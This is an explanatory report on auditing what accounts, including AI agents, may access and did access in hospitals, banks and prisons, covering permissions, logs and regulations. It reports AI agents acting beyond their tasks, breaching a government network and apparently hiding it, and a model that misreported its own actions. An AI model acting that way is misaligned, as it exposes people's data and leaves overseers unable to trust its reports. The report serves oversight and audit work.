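# Auditing what automated systems were permitted to touch: access controls and logs in hospitals, banks and prisons, and their use for AI agents

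## What an access audit has to establish

Access control is the part of information security that determines who may see or change what, for example which nurse may open a patient's chart, which clerk may release a payment, or which officer may alter a prisoner's release date. In an access audit, an auditor later picks a record or transaction and works out who accessed it, under what authority and why. Hospitals, banks and prisons have long audited their employees' access this way. They now have to do the same for AI systems, which log in to the same software and do some of the same work.

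An auditor has four questions to answer about any access:

1. What was the account permitted to do at that moment?
2. What did it do?
3. Who was acting, and under whose authority?
4. What was the access for?

The evidence for each is in a different place. What an account could do depends on how administrators had configured the system on that day, which may differ a good deal from the current configuration. What the account did should be in the system's logs. To find out who was acting, an auditor has to tie the account to a person or a program, and then find whoever gave the instruction. Purpose is difficult to establish because most of the evidence for it lies outside the system that holds the record, in an appointment book, a referral or a customer's phone call. A chart system can record that an account opened a chart at 14:10 without recording why.

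### A permitted access that was still improper

An auditor can learn very little about the others from a good answer to one of these questions. In September 2024 an AI note-taker from the transcription company Otter joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital where doctors were discussing liver patients. According to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), nobody in the meeting had invited it. It joined through the private calendar of a doctor who had stopped working at the hospital fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed the discussion of seven patients, then emailed a summary and the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation list, twelve of whom no longer worked there. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the same outline and attributes it to the authorities.

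The note-taker technically had permission to be in the meeting, since its invitation was valid and nobody had hacked or forged anything. Its actions were also clear because it had sent the evidence to 65 people, so a formal log would have added little. The problem was authority and purpose. The note-taker's only link to the meeting was a doctor who no longer worked at the hospital, and the hospital had no reason to give a former colleague's software access to a discussion of seven patients. As Brinsa points out, the reason for the access had expired and no system was checking for that.

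Employees produce the same pattern without AI. A ward clerk who looks up a neighbor's test results uses a login issued by the hospital, opens a chart the clerk's job allows, and leaves an accurate entry in the log. An auditor who checked only permissions and logs would approve this access, because only its purpose is wrong.

### Terms

A *permission* is the right of a given account to perform a given action on a given record or system, such as a nurse's account reading a patient's chart. Large institutions can't grant permissions one by one, so they group them into *roles*, named sets of permissions that everyone who does a certain job receives, such as "ward nurse" or "payments clerk". People keep old roles when they change jobs, and administrators add exceptions, so an auditor wants to know the account's *effective permissions*, meaning everything it could do at a given moment after the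 system has combined its roles, groups, exceptions and denials. These limits hold only if every request must pass through an *enforcement point*, the component that allows or refuses it. If some requests can bypass that component, nothing enforces the limits on them, whatever the written policy.

An *access log* is the automatic record of each time an account reads or changes something. An *audit trail* combines the access logs with the permission, approval and identity records that an auditor needs to reconstruct what happened and judge it. An institution with good logs can still have a poor audit trail. For example, it may be able to show that an account opened a chart last March but have no copy of the permissions the account held at the time.

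Several controls apply to people who already have legitimate access. *Separation of duties* means that no party may complete a sensitive transaction alone, so the clerk who enters a large payment can't also release it. *Privileged access management*, or PAM, covers the tools and rules that issue, limit, record and withdraw administrator-level access, which lets someone change other people's permissions or, in a badly built system, the logs. *Just-in-time access* is a permission that the system grants for one task and a short period, then removes automatically. *Break-glass access* is an emergency override that lets a user past a restriction, but the user must state a reason and someone later reviews the override.

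A *service account* is an account used by a program rather than a person, such as the nightly job that copies laboratory results into charts. An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Because it chooses its actions, a programmer can't predict its behavior by reading the code, as they can with the nightly job. A *tool call* is a request the agent makes to another program, for example to read a chart or submit a payment. *Delegation* is a grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, which may pass part of it to further agents. Delegation makes it much harder to establish who acted, especially when the agent works under a person's own login.

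### What the three sectors protect

In a hospital, an access audit may cover patient charts and drug cabinets. Unauthorized reading of a chart is itself a harm, because the disclosure can't be undone. Wrong changes are also harmful, and a missing allergy can kill. But a doctor locked out of a chart in an emergency may also hurt the patient, so hospitals tend to let clinical staff read widely and check their access afterwards. The drug cabinet is a locked dispenser on the ward that opens when a nurse logs in. The main concern is theft, particularly of opioids, so the auditor compares what left the drawer with what doctors ordered and what patients received.

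A bank guards its ledger, the record of who holds and owes what, and the payment messages that instruct another institution to move money. Reading a customer's balance without permission is also a breach, but the big losses come from writing false ledger entries or sending genuine-looking payment messages that another bank acts on before anyone notices. Separation of duties is easier to apply in a bank than on a hospital ward, partly because a payment can usually wait ten minutes for a second person to approve it, while treatment often can't.

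A prison keeps a custody record for each person it holds. The record includes the court order or sentence that justifies holding them, and staff use it to work out the release date. A wrong date keeps someone locked up past the end of their lawful sentence or lets them out early. Electronic cell doors have permissions and logs like other systems, but one bad command to a door can get somebody hurt within seconds.

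### An agent with one chart to read

In a fictional hospital, a doctor wants to start a patient on an expensive arthritis drug. The patient's insurer will pay only if it approves the treatment beforehand, a step American hospitals call prior authorization. The doctor gives the paperwork to an AI agent.

- Its task is to read the patient's chart, draft the request for approval and submit it to the insurer.
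- It has three tools: one reads charts, one saves a draft, and one sends a finished request through the insurer's portal.
- It may read this patient's chart and nobody else's. It may not change the chart, place orders or prescribe. It may send one request, to this patient's insurer, and its authority ends when the request has gone.

The hospital is fictional, but Brinsa says hospital agents can now start prior authorizations, schedule appointments and support discharge planning.

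This small task combines the hospital's risk with the bank's, because the agent reads private information and then makes a submission that involves money. All four questions soon become hard to answer. The doctor meant to authorize access to one chart, but if the hospital gave the agent the same role as the clinic's staff, its effective permissions cover every patient in the clinic. The chart system logs the reading and the insurer's portal logs the submission, but possibly nobody has linked the two records. The logs may also show the doctor's name next to actions the doctor never took.

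Suppose the agent opened ten-year-old psychiatric notes while preparing a request to an insurer for an arthritis drug. It had permission to open them, and the log entry is accurate. To judge whether reading the notes helped with the request, someone would have to know what the insurer asks for and what in the task led the agent to them.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Hospitals are already deploying AI agents, though much of the evidence on how many comes from vendors. Imprivata, which manages staff access for hospitals and now also sells identity management for AI agents, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) states that 28% of respondents reported agents in live production, another 44% reported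 pilots or proofs of concept, and 21% planned to deploy within a year.

Reporters have quoted the survey's headline figure, 72%, in different ways. In Pennic's account, 72% of the organizations had "AI tools or agents" in use without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". That includes a doctor's unapproved chatbot as well as an agent with access to charts, and a few instances could count as "occasionally". TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) applied the figure to agentic tools alone, and Bettelheim left out "at least occasionally". Only 28% had agents in production, so a good part of the 72% is probably pilots and ordinary AI tools. The survey also found that 37% described their way of provisioning agents (giving each one an identity and a set of permissions) as ad hoc or unapproved, a result that is quoted less often but is closer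 to an auditor's concerns.

It isn't clear what 86% of the same leaders were confident about. Pennic reports that they were confident they could fully control and govern what agents do, while TechTarget reports that they were confident they had, or would soon have, visibility into it. TechTarget's weaker version is more consistent with another answer, in which only 17% thought their existing identity and access systems would be adequate without adaptation.

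Surveys of other people in health care give different figures for unapproved AI, but all are substantial. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical software, found that 40% of the health professionals and administrators it surveyed had come across an unauthorized AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. An auditor can't ask for the logs of a tool that nobody knew about, and *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 health care leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge.

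The most direct figure on auditing agents that an organization knows about comes from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which was not specific to health care. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports that 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. It also reports that 70% had handed over to AI some decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier.

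Illumio, which published that survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*), sells network segmentation, software that walls off parts of a network from one another. It advises restricting what agents can reach, which is what its product does. This commercial interest probably shaped the questions more than the answers, because security managers have little to gain from admitting to a blind spot, yet about half of those surveyed did.

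A November survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, asked about actual failures. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 40% of organizations had been unable to reconstruct an AI agent's actions. The rate was highest in finance, at 46%, even though finance has more practice at audit than most industries. Finance may also be the industry that most often has to reconstruct what an agent did. The survey covered cloud software development, so these figures don't measure failures to trace payments.

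Thin records matter more because agents sometimes act outside their tasks. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its title figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. In Illumio's survey, 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached. The two survey questions differ too much for the figures to be averaged. According to a Cloud Security Alliance account that Bettelheim cites, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia breached non-public parts of a government network in mid-2026 and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

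OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 over safety concerns from internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could go further than its user had asked and could misreport its own actions. An auditor should worry about the misreporting as much as the overreach, because it means an agent's own summary of its work can't serve as the log. Overreach is also not simple to fix. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up when it "hits friction".

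The obvious precaution is to write down what an agent may touch and enforce those limits from outside the agent. When Illumio asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI, an explicit definition of permitted actions came last, with 25%. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that such limits are hard to define for a new agent and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow once it has become useful. He said organizations therefore put off defining the limits until they understand the agent better, and rarely do it later. Without written limits, an auditor can compare the log only with what the agent's account happened to allow.

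## Working out what an account was permitted to do on a given date

Working out what an account was permitted to do on a past date is difficult because its permissions depend on several settings, which different administrators may have changed at different times. An auditor has to combine the settings that applied that day.

### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) represents a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row is for something that can hold access, such as a user's account or a running program, and each column is for something that needs protecting, such as a file. The cell where an account's row meets a file's column lists what that account may do to that file, with entries such as "read", "write" and "owner". An empty cell means no access.

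The matrix changes as people share things, and Lampson gave rules for who may change it. The owner of a file can add any entry to that file's column. An account can also pass on an entry it holds if the entry carries a "copy flag", and the account decides whether the recipient may pass it on again. Lampson wrote that without the flag, nothing would stop a buggy program from giving away its access.

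A hospital with 5,000 accounts and a million charts would need a table with five billion cells, so real systems store lists instead of the whole table. They organize these by column, as an access control list attached to each object, or by row, as a list of what each account can reach. Access control lists make it easy to see who can open a given chart, but an auditor who wants to know everything one account could open has to search every list.

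### One account, worked through

Large institutions fill in the matrix through roles. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues) describes role-based access control with three lists: which users hold which roles, which permissions each role includes, and which senior roles contain junior ones. A user has the permissions of every role assigned to them and of any junior roles those roles contain. The same user can therefore hold a role both directly and through a senior role. If an administrator revoked the direct assignment on 1 March, the account may still have had the role's permissions on 2 March.

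Groups, exceptions and denials complicate things further. Take a nurse at the fictional hospital, whose account has these settings in December 2026:

| Setting | What it grants or forbids | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Role: ward nurse | Read charts on Ward 4; change charts on Ward 4 | 2023 |
| Role: clinic coordinator | Read charts in the arthritis clinic; send requests to insurers | June 2026 |
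| Group: night cover | Read charts on Ward 5; read psychiatric notes on Wards 4 and 5 | January 2026 |
| Exception | Read the psychiatric notes of one named clinic patient | July 2026 |
| Denial | No reading of psychiatric notes | August 2026 |

An auditor works out the account's effective permissions today as follows:

1. The two roles give two permissions each, which makes four.
2. The group adds two, which makes six.
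3. The exception adds one, which makes seven.
4. The denial conflicts with two of the seven: the group's permission to read psychiatric notes on the wards, and the exception for the clinic patient.

The final number depends on how the software resolves conflicts between settings, which varies by product. Suppose R is the set of permissions from roles, G those from the group, X the exception and D those the denial covers. If a denial always overrides other settings, the effective permissions are (R ∪ G ∪ X) − D, and five remain. If the more specific setting takes priority, they are ((R ∪ G) − D) ∪ X. The exception for a named patient then applies despite the general denial, and six remain. An auditor needs to know both the settings and the software's rule for conflicts to tell whether the nurse may read that patient's notes.

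### Last March

On 14 March 2026, the coordinator role, the exception and the denial didn't exist yet, so the account could read and change charts on Ward 4, read charts on Ward 5, and read psychiatric notes on both wards.

An auditor who relied on today's settings, with denials overriding grants, would make two opposite mistakes. If the nurse had read psychiatric notes on Ward 5 that day, the auditor would call it forbidden, although the account had permission. If the log showed the nurse reading a chart in the arthritis clinic, the auditor would accept it, although the account had no such permission in March and someone should investigate how the request got past the enforcement point.

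Dates on the nurse's own settings aren't enough either. An administrator may have changed what the ward nurse role includes without touching any nurse's account, and "charts on Ward 4" covers different patients from one day to the next. To answer the question properly, the hospital has to keep a start and end time for each of these:

- the account itself, and the roles and groups it had
- the permissions in each role and group, and the roles inside other roles
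- exceptions and denials, with the name of whoever approved them
- the software's rule for settling conflicts
- the facts that permissions depend on, such as which ward a patient was on

A nightly copy of the settings is easier to keep than a full history of changes, but it misses any access that an administrator grants and withdraws between copies. That would include most just-in-time access.

Some institutions can't tell when they closed an account. The Florida Auditor General's *Incident Reporting, Maintenance Requests, Correctional Officer Timekeeping Records* (2024) describes two systems in the state's prisons, one for maintenance requests and one for staff rosters, that couldn't list the dates when administrators had deactivated accounts. As a result, the prison department couldn't show that it had promptly removed access for people who left their jobs.

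The auditors instead compared the open accounts with personnel records. In the maintenance system, 77 of 1,572 accounts belonged to people who had left between 83 and 720 days earlier. The department replied that it removes leavers' network access, which stops them from reaching the accounts from outside. The auditors answered that somebody else might still use the accounts. Their method also can't find an account that stayed open for a year after its owner left but was closed the week before the auditors looked.

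### What an account could come to be able to do

An auditor can in principle determine what an account could do on a past date, because the settings were finite and somebody could have recorded them. Security staff often want to know whether an account could ever gain a certain permission, given everyone's power to share and grant permissions. That question is harder, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general algorithm can answer it.

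Their model has an access matrix, a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. A command first checks that certain rights are in certain cells. It then performs one or more of six operations: enter or delete a right in a cell, create or destroy a subject (a row, such as an account), and create or destroy an object (a column). For example, a command for sharing a file checks that the sharer's cell contains "own", then enters "read" into a friend's cell. A starting matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it.

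The proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and "own" rights link the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, so the right that stands for the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system.

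The 1976 theorem concerns whether a right can leak anywhere in the matrix, but a hospital is more likely to ask whether a particular account can gain a right to a particular record. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) proved that no algorithm can decide this narrower question in general either. They also corrected two errors in the original paper that don't affect its main theorem.

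Several restricted kinds of system escape the result:

- If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm exists. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are not very realistic, since even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations.
- If no command can create accounts or objects, safety is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that the worst cases probably take exponential time.
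- Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, studied an early scheme by Graham and Denning in which owners control who may use their files. They found an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the system's size.
- For a standard scheme in which administrators assign users to roles, Jha and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable but again PSPACE-complete. Two simpler versions have fast algorithms, and the database company Oracle's scheme falls under one of them.
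- In 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system where the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.
- Li, Mitchell and Winsborough found fast algorithms for most safety questions in a type of system where one party delegates access decisions to another.

Jha and colleagues give the example of a bank where nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier at the same time. Bob is a loan officer. He can't become a cashier if the administrators Alice and Adam do nothing improper, because he would first have to lose the loan officer role, and only Adam can remove it. An auditor can use this kind of result to identify the people whose honesty the control depends on.

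Harrison and colleagues pointed out that the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. They also noted that real computers can hold only a limited number of objects, which makes the question decidable in principle but not easy. I think the lesson for a hospital or bank is mostly about design. If it wants to know who could ever gain a permission, it should keep the rules for granting permissions simple.

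### Permissions that nobody uses

Over-permission means rights that an account has but doesn't use. A simple measure is the share of granted permissions that went unused over some period:

over-permission = (permissions granted − permissions used) ÷ permissions granted

Suppose the nurse has five permissions. Over the past 90 days, the nurse read and changed charts on Ward 4 and read charts in the clinic, but didn't read charts on Ward 5 or send anything to an insurer. Two of the five permissions went unused, so the ratio is 40%.

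The share of access that goes unused depends heavily on what one counts. If a nurse's five permissions cover 600 charts and the nurse opened 60 of them, the unused share by chart is 90%. The share also depends on the period measured, because some tasks come up only once a year.

A job may still require a permission that hasn't been used. The nurse didn't read charts on Ward 5 that quarter because nobody asked the nurse to cover nights there. If an administrator removes the permission, the nurse will find out on the first night it's needed. Using a permission doesn't show that the job requires it either, since a ward clerk who looks up a neighbor's test results is using one. The ratio can help an auditor decide which accounts to examine first, but the auditor needs a written description of each job to judge which permissions it requires.

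Swedish law requires care providers to analyze what access their staff need, and what the risks are, before they give anyone access. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data* (2020) reports on audits of eight providers. Seven had never done this analysis, and the eighth had done it with some shortcomings. The authority also found that seven providers let staff see more than their tasks strictly required. It imposed seven fines, from 2.5 million to 30 million kronor. The amounts are a poor guide to how bad each provider's controls were, because the law caps fines on public bodies at 10 million kronor and sets a much higher limit for companies.

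The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection tells providers in its guidance that they can't replace this analysis by giving everyone with the same medical license the same permissions. Training staff, having them sign confidentiality undertakings and checking the logs for misuse afterwards don't replace it either.

A Portuguese hospital center had too many accounts, and some had too much access. The national data protection authority fined the center, Barreiro Montijo, €400,000 in July 2018. Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* reports that the hospital had 985 registered doctor profiles but only 296 doctors. Techzine's *Portuguese hospital receives GDPR fine for inadequate patient data security* reports that nine social workers had access to clinical data and that a test profile gave unlimited access to patient records.

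The 985 profiles made the headlines, but Garrigues' *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal* attributes €300,000 of the fine to letting professionals see far too much patient data, and €100,000 to the missing security measures that the surplus profiles revealed. Deleting all 689 surplus profiles would still have left every real doctor able to open every patient's file, whatever the doctor's specialty. The hospital contested the fine. IAPP's *Portuguese hospital fined 400,000 euros for GDPR violations* reports that the hospital argued, among other things, that Portugal had not yet formally appointed the authority as its supervisor under the EU's data protection law.

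### Access reviews

Institutions try to catch surplus permissions through periodic access reviews, in which a manager confirms or withdraws the access of each account on a list. The main financial rules that set minimum intervals for these reviews are the technical standards under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies (Part 500), and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard.

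| Rule | Minimum frequency of review |
|---|---|
| DORA technical standards | Every six months for systems that support critical or important functions; yearly for other systems |
| New York Part 500 | Yearly |
| PCI DSS, user accounts | Every six months |
| PCI DSS, application and system accounts | At an interval the organization sets through its own risk analysis |

PCI DSS also requires organizations to give application and system accounts only the permissions they need to operate, but it lets each organization choose how often to review those permissions, presumably because a program's needs change less often than an employee's. That reasoning is weaker for an AI agent with a service account, because the agent's tasks may change every hour.

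A review is of little use to an auditor unless someone records it. Managers in Florida's prison department told the state's Auditor General that they reviewed access to the maintenance system only when there was an issue, and they kept no records of these reviews. For the roster system, they described quarterly reviews of senior staff's access but had no documents recording them. Individual prisons had no process for quarterly reviews. One former employee's access to the roster system stayed active for 889 days.

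A department's access reviews can also leave out permissions inside an important system. The Florida Auditor General's *Offender Based Information System* (2017) covers the system that Florida's prisons use to manage sentences, transfers and releases. The department's review procedure covered network and data center accounts but not permissions inside the offender system. The auditors found that all 36 people in the IT office with access to the system's live data had inappropriate or unnecessary permissions. Twenty-five were programmers who could change live records. Eight had both a database administrator's profile and a programmer's, and the other three had a programming profile that gave them more access than their jobs required.

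Leftover accounts were a smaller problem in that system. The auditors compared 767 accounts in health services and inmate classification with a list of people who had left. They found two leavers' accounts still open, one of them 355 days after its owner left, but nobody had used either account after its owner's departure. Such accounts are easy to find by matching two lists, which may be why audits so often report them. The 25 programmers were harder to find, because someone had to know what a programmer's job was and what the profile allowed.

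Some permissions don't appear on any list that a manager would review. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) explains how the Otter bot got into the liver meeting described earlier. The former doctor had joined the meeting group with a personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organizer never removed it. The invitation was therefore in a private calendar when the doctor installed Otter on a personal device in the month of the meeting. Closing the doctor's hospital accounts would not have removed the invitation.

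The hospital responded in part by blocking AI transcription tools on its own network. That probably wouldn't have stopped this bot, which came in through an outside account. To address the cause more directly, the commissioner's office recommended that the hospital audit how it removes departing staff's access, including calendar invitations, and use a virtual lobby where the host must admit each participant by hand. It also told the hospital to ask Otter directly to delete the patients' information. The hospital had left that to the former doctor, who never replied.

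### What changes with agents

Legal scholar Teresa Scassa describes the Otter bot as the doctor's AI agent in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The bot had inherited the doctor's invitation, but agents inside hospitals often inherit much more. Brinsa reports that 35% of the organizations in Imprivata's survey run agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% use a mix of delegated identities and service accounts, and 16% use service accounts alone.

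If the nurse in the example asks an agent to prepare and send one clinic patient's insurance request, the agent needs two of the five permissions, and only for that patient. Under the nurse's login, it has all five. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that an agent's authority should be limited to what the person delegated, and that the organization running the agent may restrict it further. An action would then be permitted only if the nurse may do it, the nurse delegated it, and the hospital allows agents to do it. An auditor would need dated records of all three, and the only record of the delegation may be a sentence the nurse typed.

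An agent with its own service account doesn't inherit its user's permissions, but it can reveal information the user isn't permitted to see. Suppose the agent is allowed to read psychiatric notes and a clerk is not. If the clerk asks the agent to summarize a patient's chart, the summary might reveal what the notes contain. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the requester lacks. To determine what the clerk could see, an auditor has to check both the clerk's own permissions in the access matrix and everything the clerk could get an agent to fetch.

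Agents can also gain tools while running. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A tool may come with its own credentials, so connecting one can extend what an agent can access without changing the agent's account. The auditor therefore needs to know which tools were available at the time of each call and what credentials they used.

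An agent that starts other agents adds rows to the access matrix as it works, so guarantees that assume a fixed set of accounts no longer hold. A review held every six months may also miss an agent that existed for one afternoon. Lampson's copy flag would help, because an agent without it couldn't pass on its access.

The hardest permissions to audit are those that combine across systems. The chart system lets the agent read psychiatric notes, and the insurer's portal lets it attach documents to a request. Neither system has a permission called "send psychiatric notes to an insurer", so no administrator decided whether the agent should have it. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. To determine what the agent could do across systems, an auditor has to work out its effective permissions in each one and also trace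 which information it could carry from one to another.

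## What access logs record, what they omit and how they are protected

After establishing what an account was permitted to do, an auditor needs to find out what it did. That evidence is in the access log, which contains only the events a system was programmed to record.

### From a click to a log entry

CareWeb, the chart system of the University of Michigan Health System, keeps a very simple log. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, list its four main fields: the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. In their sample log, Dr. Dave opens Alice's chart at 11:22:43 on 3 January 2010. In a typical system of this kind, the entry comes about as follows:

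1. Dr. Dave logs in, and the server ties the session to Dr. Dave's account.
2. Dr. Dave clicks on Alice's name, and the browser asks the server for her chart.
3. The server checks whether the account may open it.
4. The server fetches the chart from the database and sends it to the screen.
5. The server adds a row to the log. It takes the time from its own clock, the user from the session, the patient from the request and the action from a list of codes.

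CareWeb adds an entry each time an employee opens a record through it, so the entry doesn't depend on Dr. Dave's honesty. This works only if a programmer has included step 5 in that route to the chart. A database administrator who reads the same tables directly bypasses step 5, so only a separate log in the database could record that access.

HL7, an organization that sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a fuller format called AuditEvent as part of its FHIR standard. (AuditEvent uses the word "agent" for anyone or anything that took part in an event, human or not.) The same chart view could look like this in the two formats:

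| | CareWeb | AuditEvent |
|---|---|---|
| When | Time of the view | Time of the view and, separately, the time the system recorded it |
| Who | Dr. Dave | Dr. Dave, Dr. Dave's role, any other person or program involved, and who started the request |
| What data | Alice's chart | Alice's chart, the particular documents opened, and any search terms |
| What happened | A code for the view | A code for the view, and whether it succeeded |
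| From where | – | Network address |
| On what basis | – | The policy that allowed it and the stated purpose |
| Who made the entry | – | The system that detected the event |

Most of the extra fields are optional. An entry can follow the standard and still contain little more than CareWeb's four fields.

Commercial chart systems often record much smaller steps. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces some entries from Epic, a widely used American system. One worker selected the tab for a patient's encounters at 2:15:00 and the tab for other orders at 2:18:23. The entries do not show whether the worker spent those 203 seconds reading or talking to a colleague. They also do not show what was on the screen.

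This level of detail produces many entries. In one intensive care unit, 3,303 workers generated 2,840,249 entries for 382 newborns in four months, or about 7,400 per baby. More entries don't always make the account clearer. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) points out that vendors track different things in different detail, that a log may lack the detail to describe complicated work, and that studies have found varying degrees of inaccuracy.

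### What the rules require

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, has a one-sentence logging rule. *Technical safeguards*, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), requires hospitals and insurers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing electronic patient data. The rule doesn't specify which events to log or which fields each entry needs. The same section limits access to people and "software programs" with access rights, so the restriction already applies to AI agents.

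In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter security rule and stated that the safeguards apply to electronic patient data whatever the technology, with AI among its examples. The proposal would require organizations to deploy technology or technical controls that record and identify activity in their relevant systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals.

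The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which sets up a common European space for health data, requires the logging component of a chart system to record who accessed data and when, whose data it was, which categories it belonged to and where it came from. The requirement also covers AI systems whose makers claim that they work with chart systems. It applies from March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 for images, test results and discharge reports.

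The EU's AI Act also requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically, and it sets a minimum of six months for keeping the logs (Zhang, 2026, *Right to History*). These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

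American prisons that use the FBI's criminal justice data have to follow the FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2024), which goes into much more detail. Its list of events includes:

- every login attempt and every attempt to change a password
- every attempt to read, create, change or delete a file or other resource, or to change the permissions on it
- everything that administrator-level accounts do
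- every attempt by a user to open, alter or destroy the log itself

The log must include failed attempts for the first two and the last. When someone searches the national index of criminal histories, the log must also identify the operator, the agency authorized to receive the answer, the person who requested it and anyone who received it secondhand. If an officer runs a search for a colleague, the log names both. The FBI released a new version of the policy in June 2026, but the changes listed in the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) do not affect these logging rules.

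Financial rules focus more on reconstructing transactions. New York's Part 500 requires records from which a company can reconstruct its material transactions, and separate records for detecting and responding to cyberattacks. A bank could meet the transaction requirement without logging when an employee only reads a customer's balance. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, does require a log of each person's access to card data.

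| Rule | What the log must contain | Refused attempts | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | "Activity", with no further detail | Not mentioned | Not stated in the logging rule |
| EU health data regulation | Who, whose data, categories, time, origin of the data | Not mentioned | No fixed period; systems must support different ones |
| FBI policy | Type of event, time, place, source, outcome, identities | Required | At least one year |
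| PCI DSS | User, type of event, time, outcome, origin, what it affected | Required | At least one year |
| New York Part 500 | Enough to reconstruct material transactions and detect attacks | Not mentioned | Five years for transactions, three for attacks |

### Seven logs from Portuguese hospitals

*Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* (Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues, 2013) examined what hospitals' logs contained. The researchers approached eight Portuguese hospitals, and three refused to take part. Of the other five, four gave interviews and four sent data. The researchers received seven logs: two from radiology systems, two from medical image archives and three from patient record systems.

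The interviews showed that the hospitals paid little attention to logs. The hospitals had 21 information systems on average, but each IT manager was certain of only one that kept a log. In four of the five hospitals, the researchers knew of at least one other system that did. The managers said that people very rarely or never asked for log data, and that they didn't see checking who read patients' records as part of their own job. In one hospital, IT staff had switched off the log in a laboratory system. Managers mentioned disk space and slower software as drawbacks of logging.

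To judge the logs, the researchers compared lists of recommended fields from several publications, including the American standard ASTM E2147, and settled on four essential fields: the user, the date and time, the patient, and the document or information accessed. Only three of the seven logs had all four. Three had a proper structure, while the other four looked more like programmers' debugging notes.

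The two groups of three overlap less than one might expect, because only two logs had both the essential fields and a proper structure. Both had other faults:

- One had values in only 40% of its fields. In 1.6% of its sessions, the user apparently did something after logging out.
- The other had values in 96% of its fields, but it mixed different date formats and sometimes left out the seconds.

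None of the seven logs recorded whether summer time was in force. When Portugal's clocks go back in October, 1:30 a.m. happens twice, and an auditor can't tell from these logs which one an entry refers to. The FBI policy avoids this by requiring times to be in Coordinated Universal Time or to include the local offset from it. The seven logs also had no function for recording who had opened them.

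The study is small and its data are from 2011 and 2012, so its proportions can't be applied to hospitals today. Portugal also had no law at the time requiring hospitals to keep complete and secure logs. But the hospitals had agreed to be studied, so the sample probably doesn't exaggerate how bad things were. Cruz-Correia and colleagues blame most of the faults on customers who never asked their suppliers for proper logs, not on technical difficulty.

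### Accesses that leave no entry

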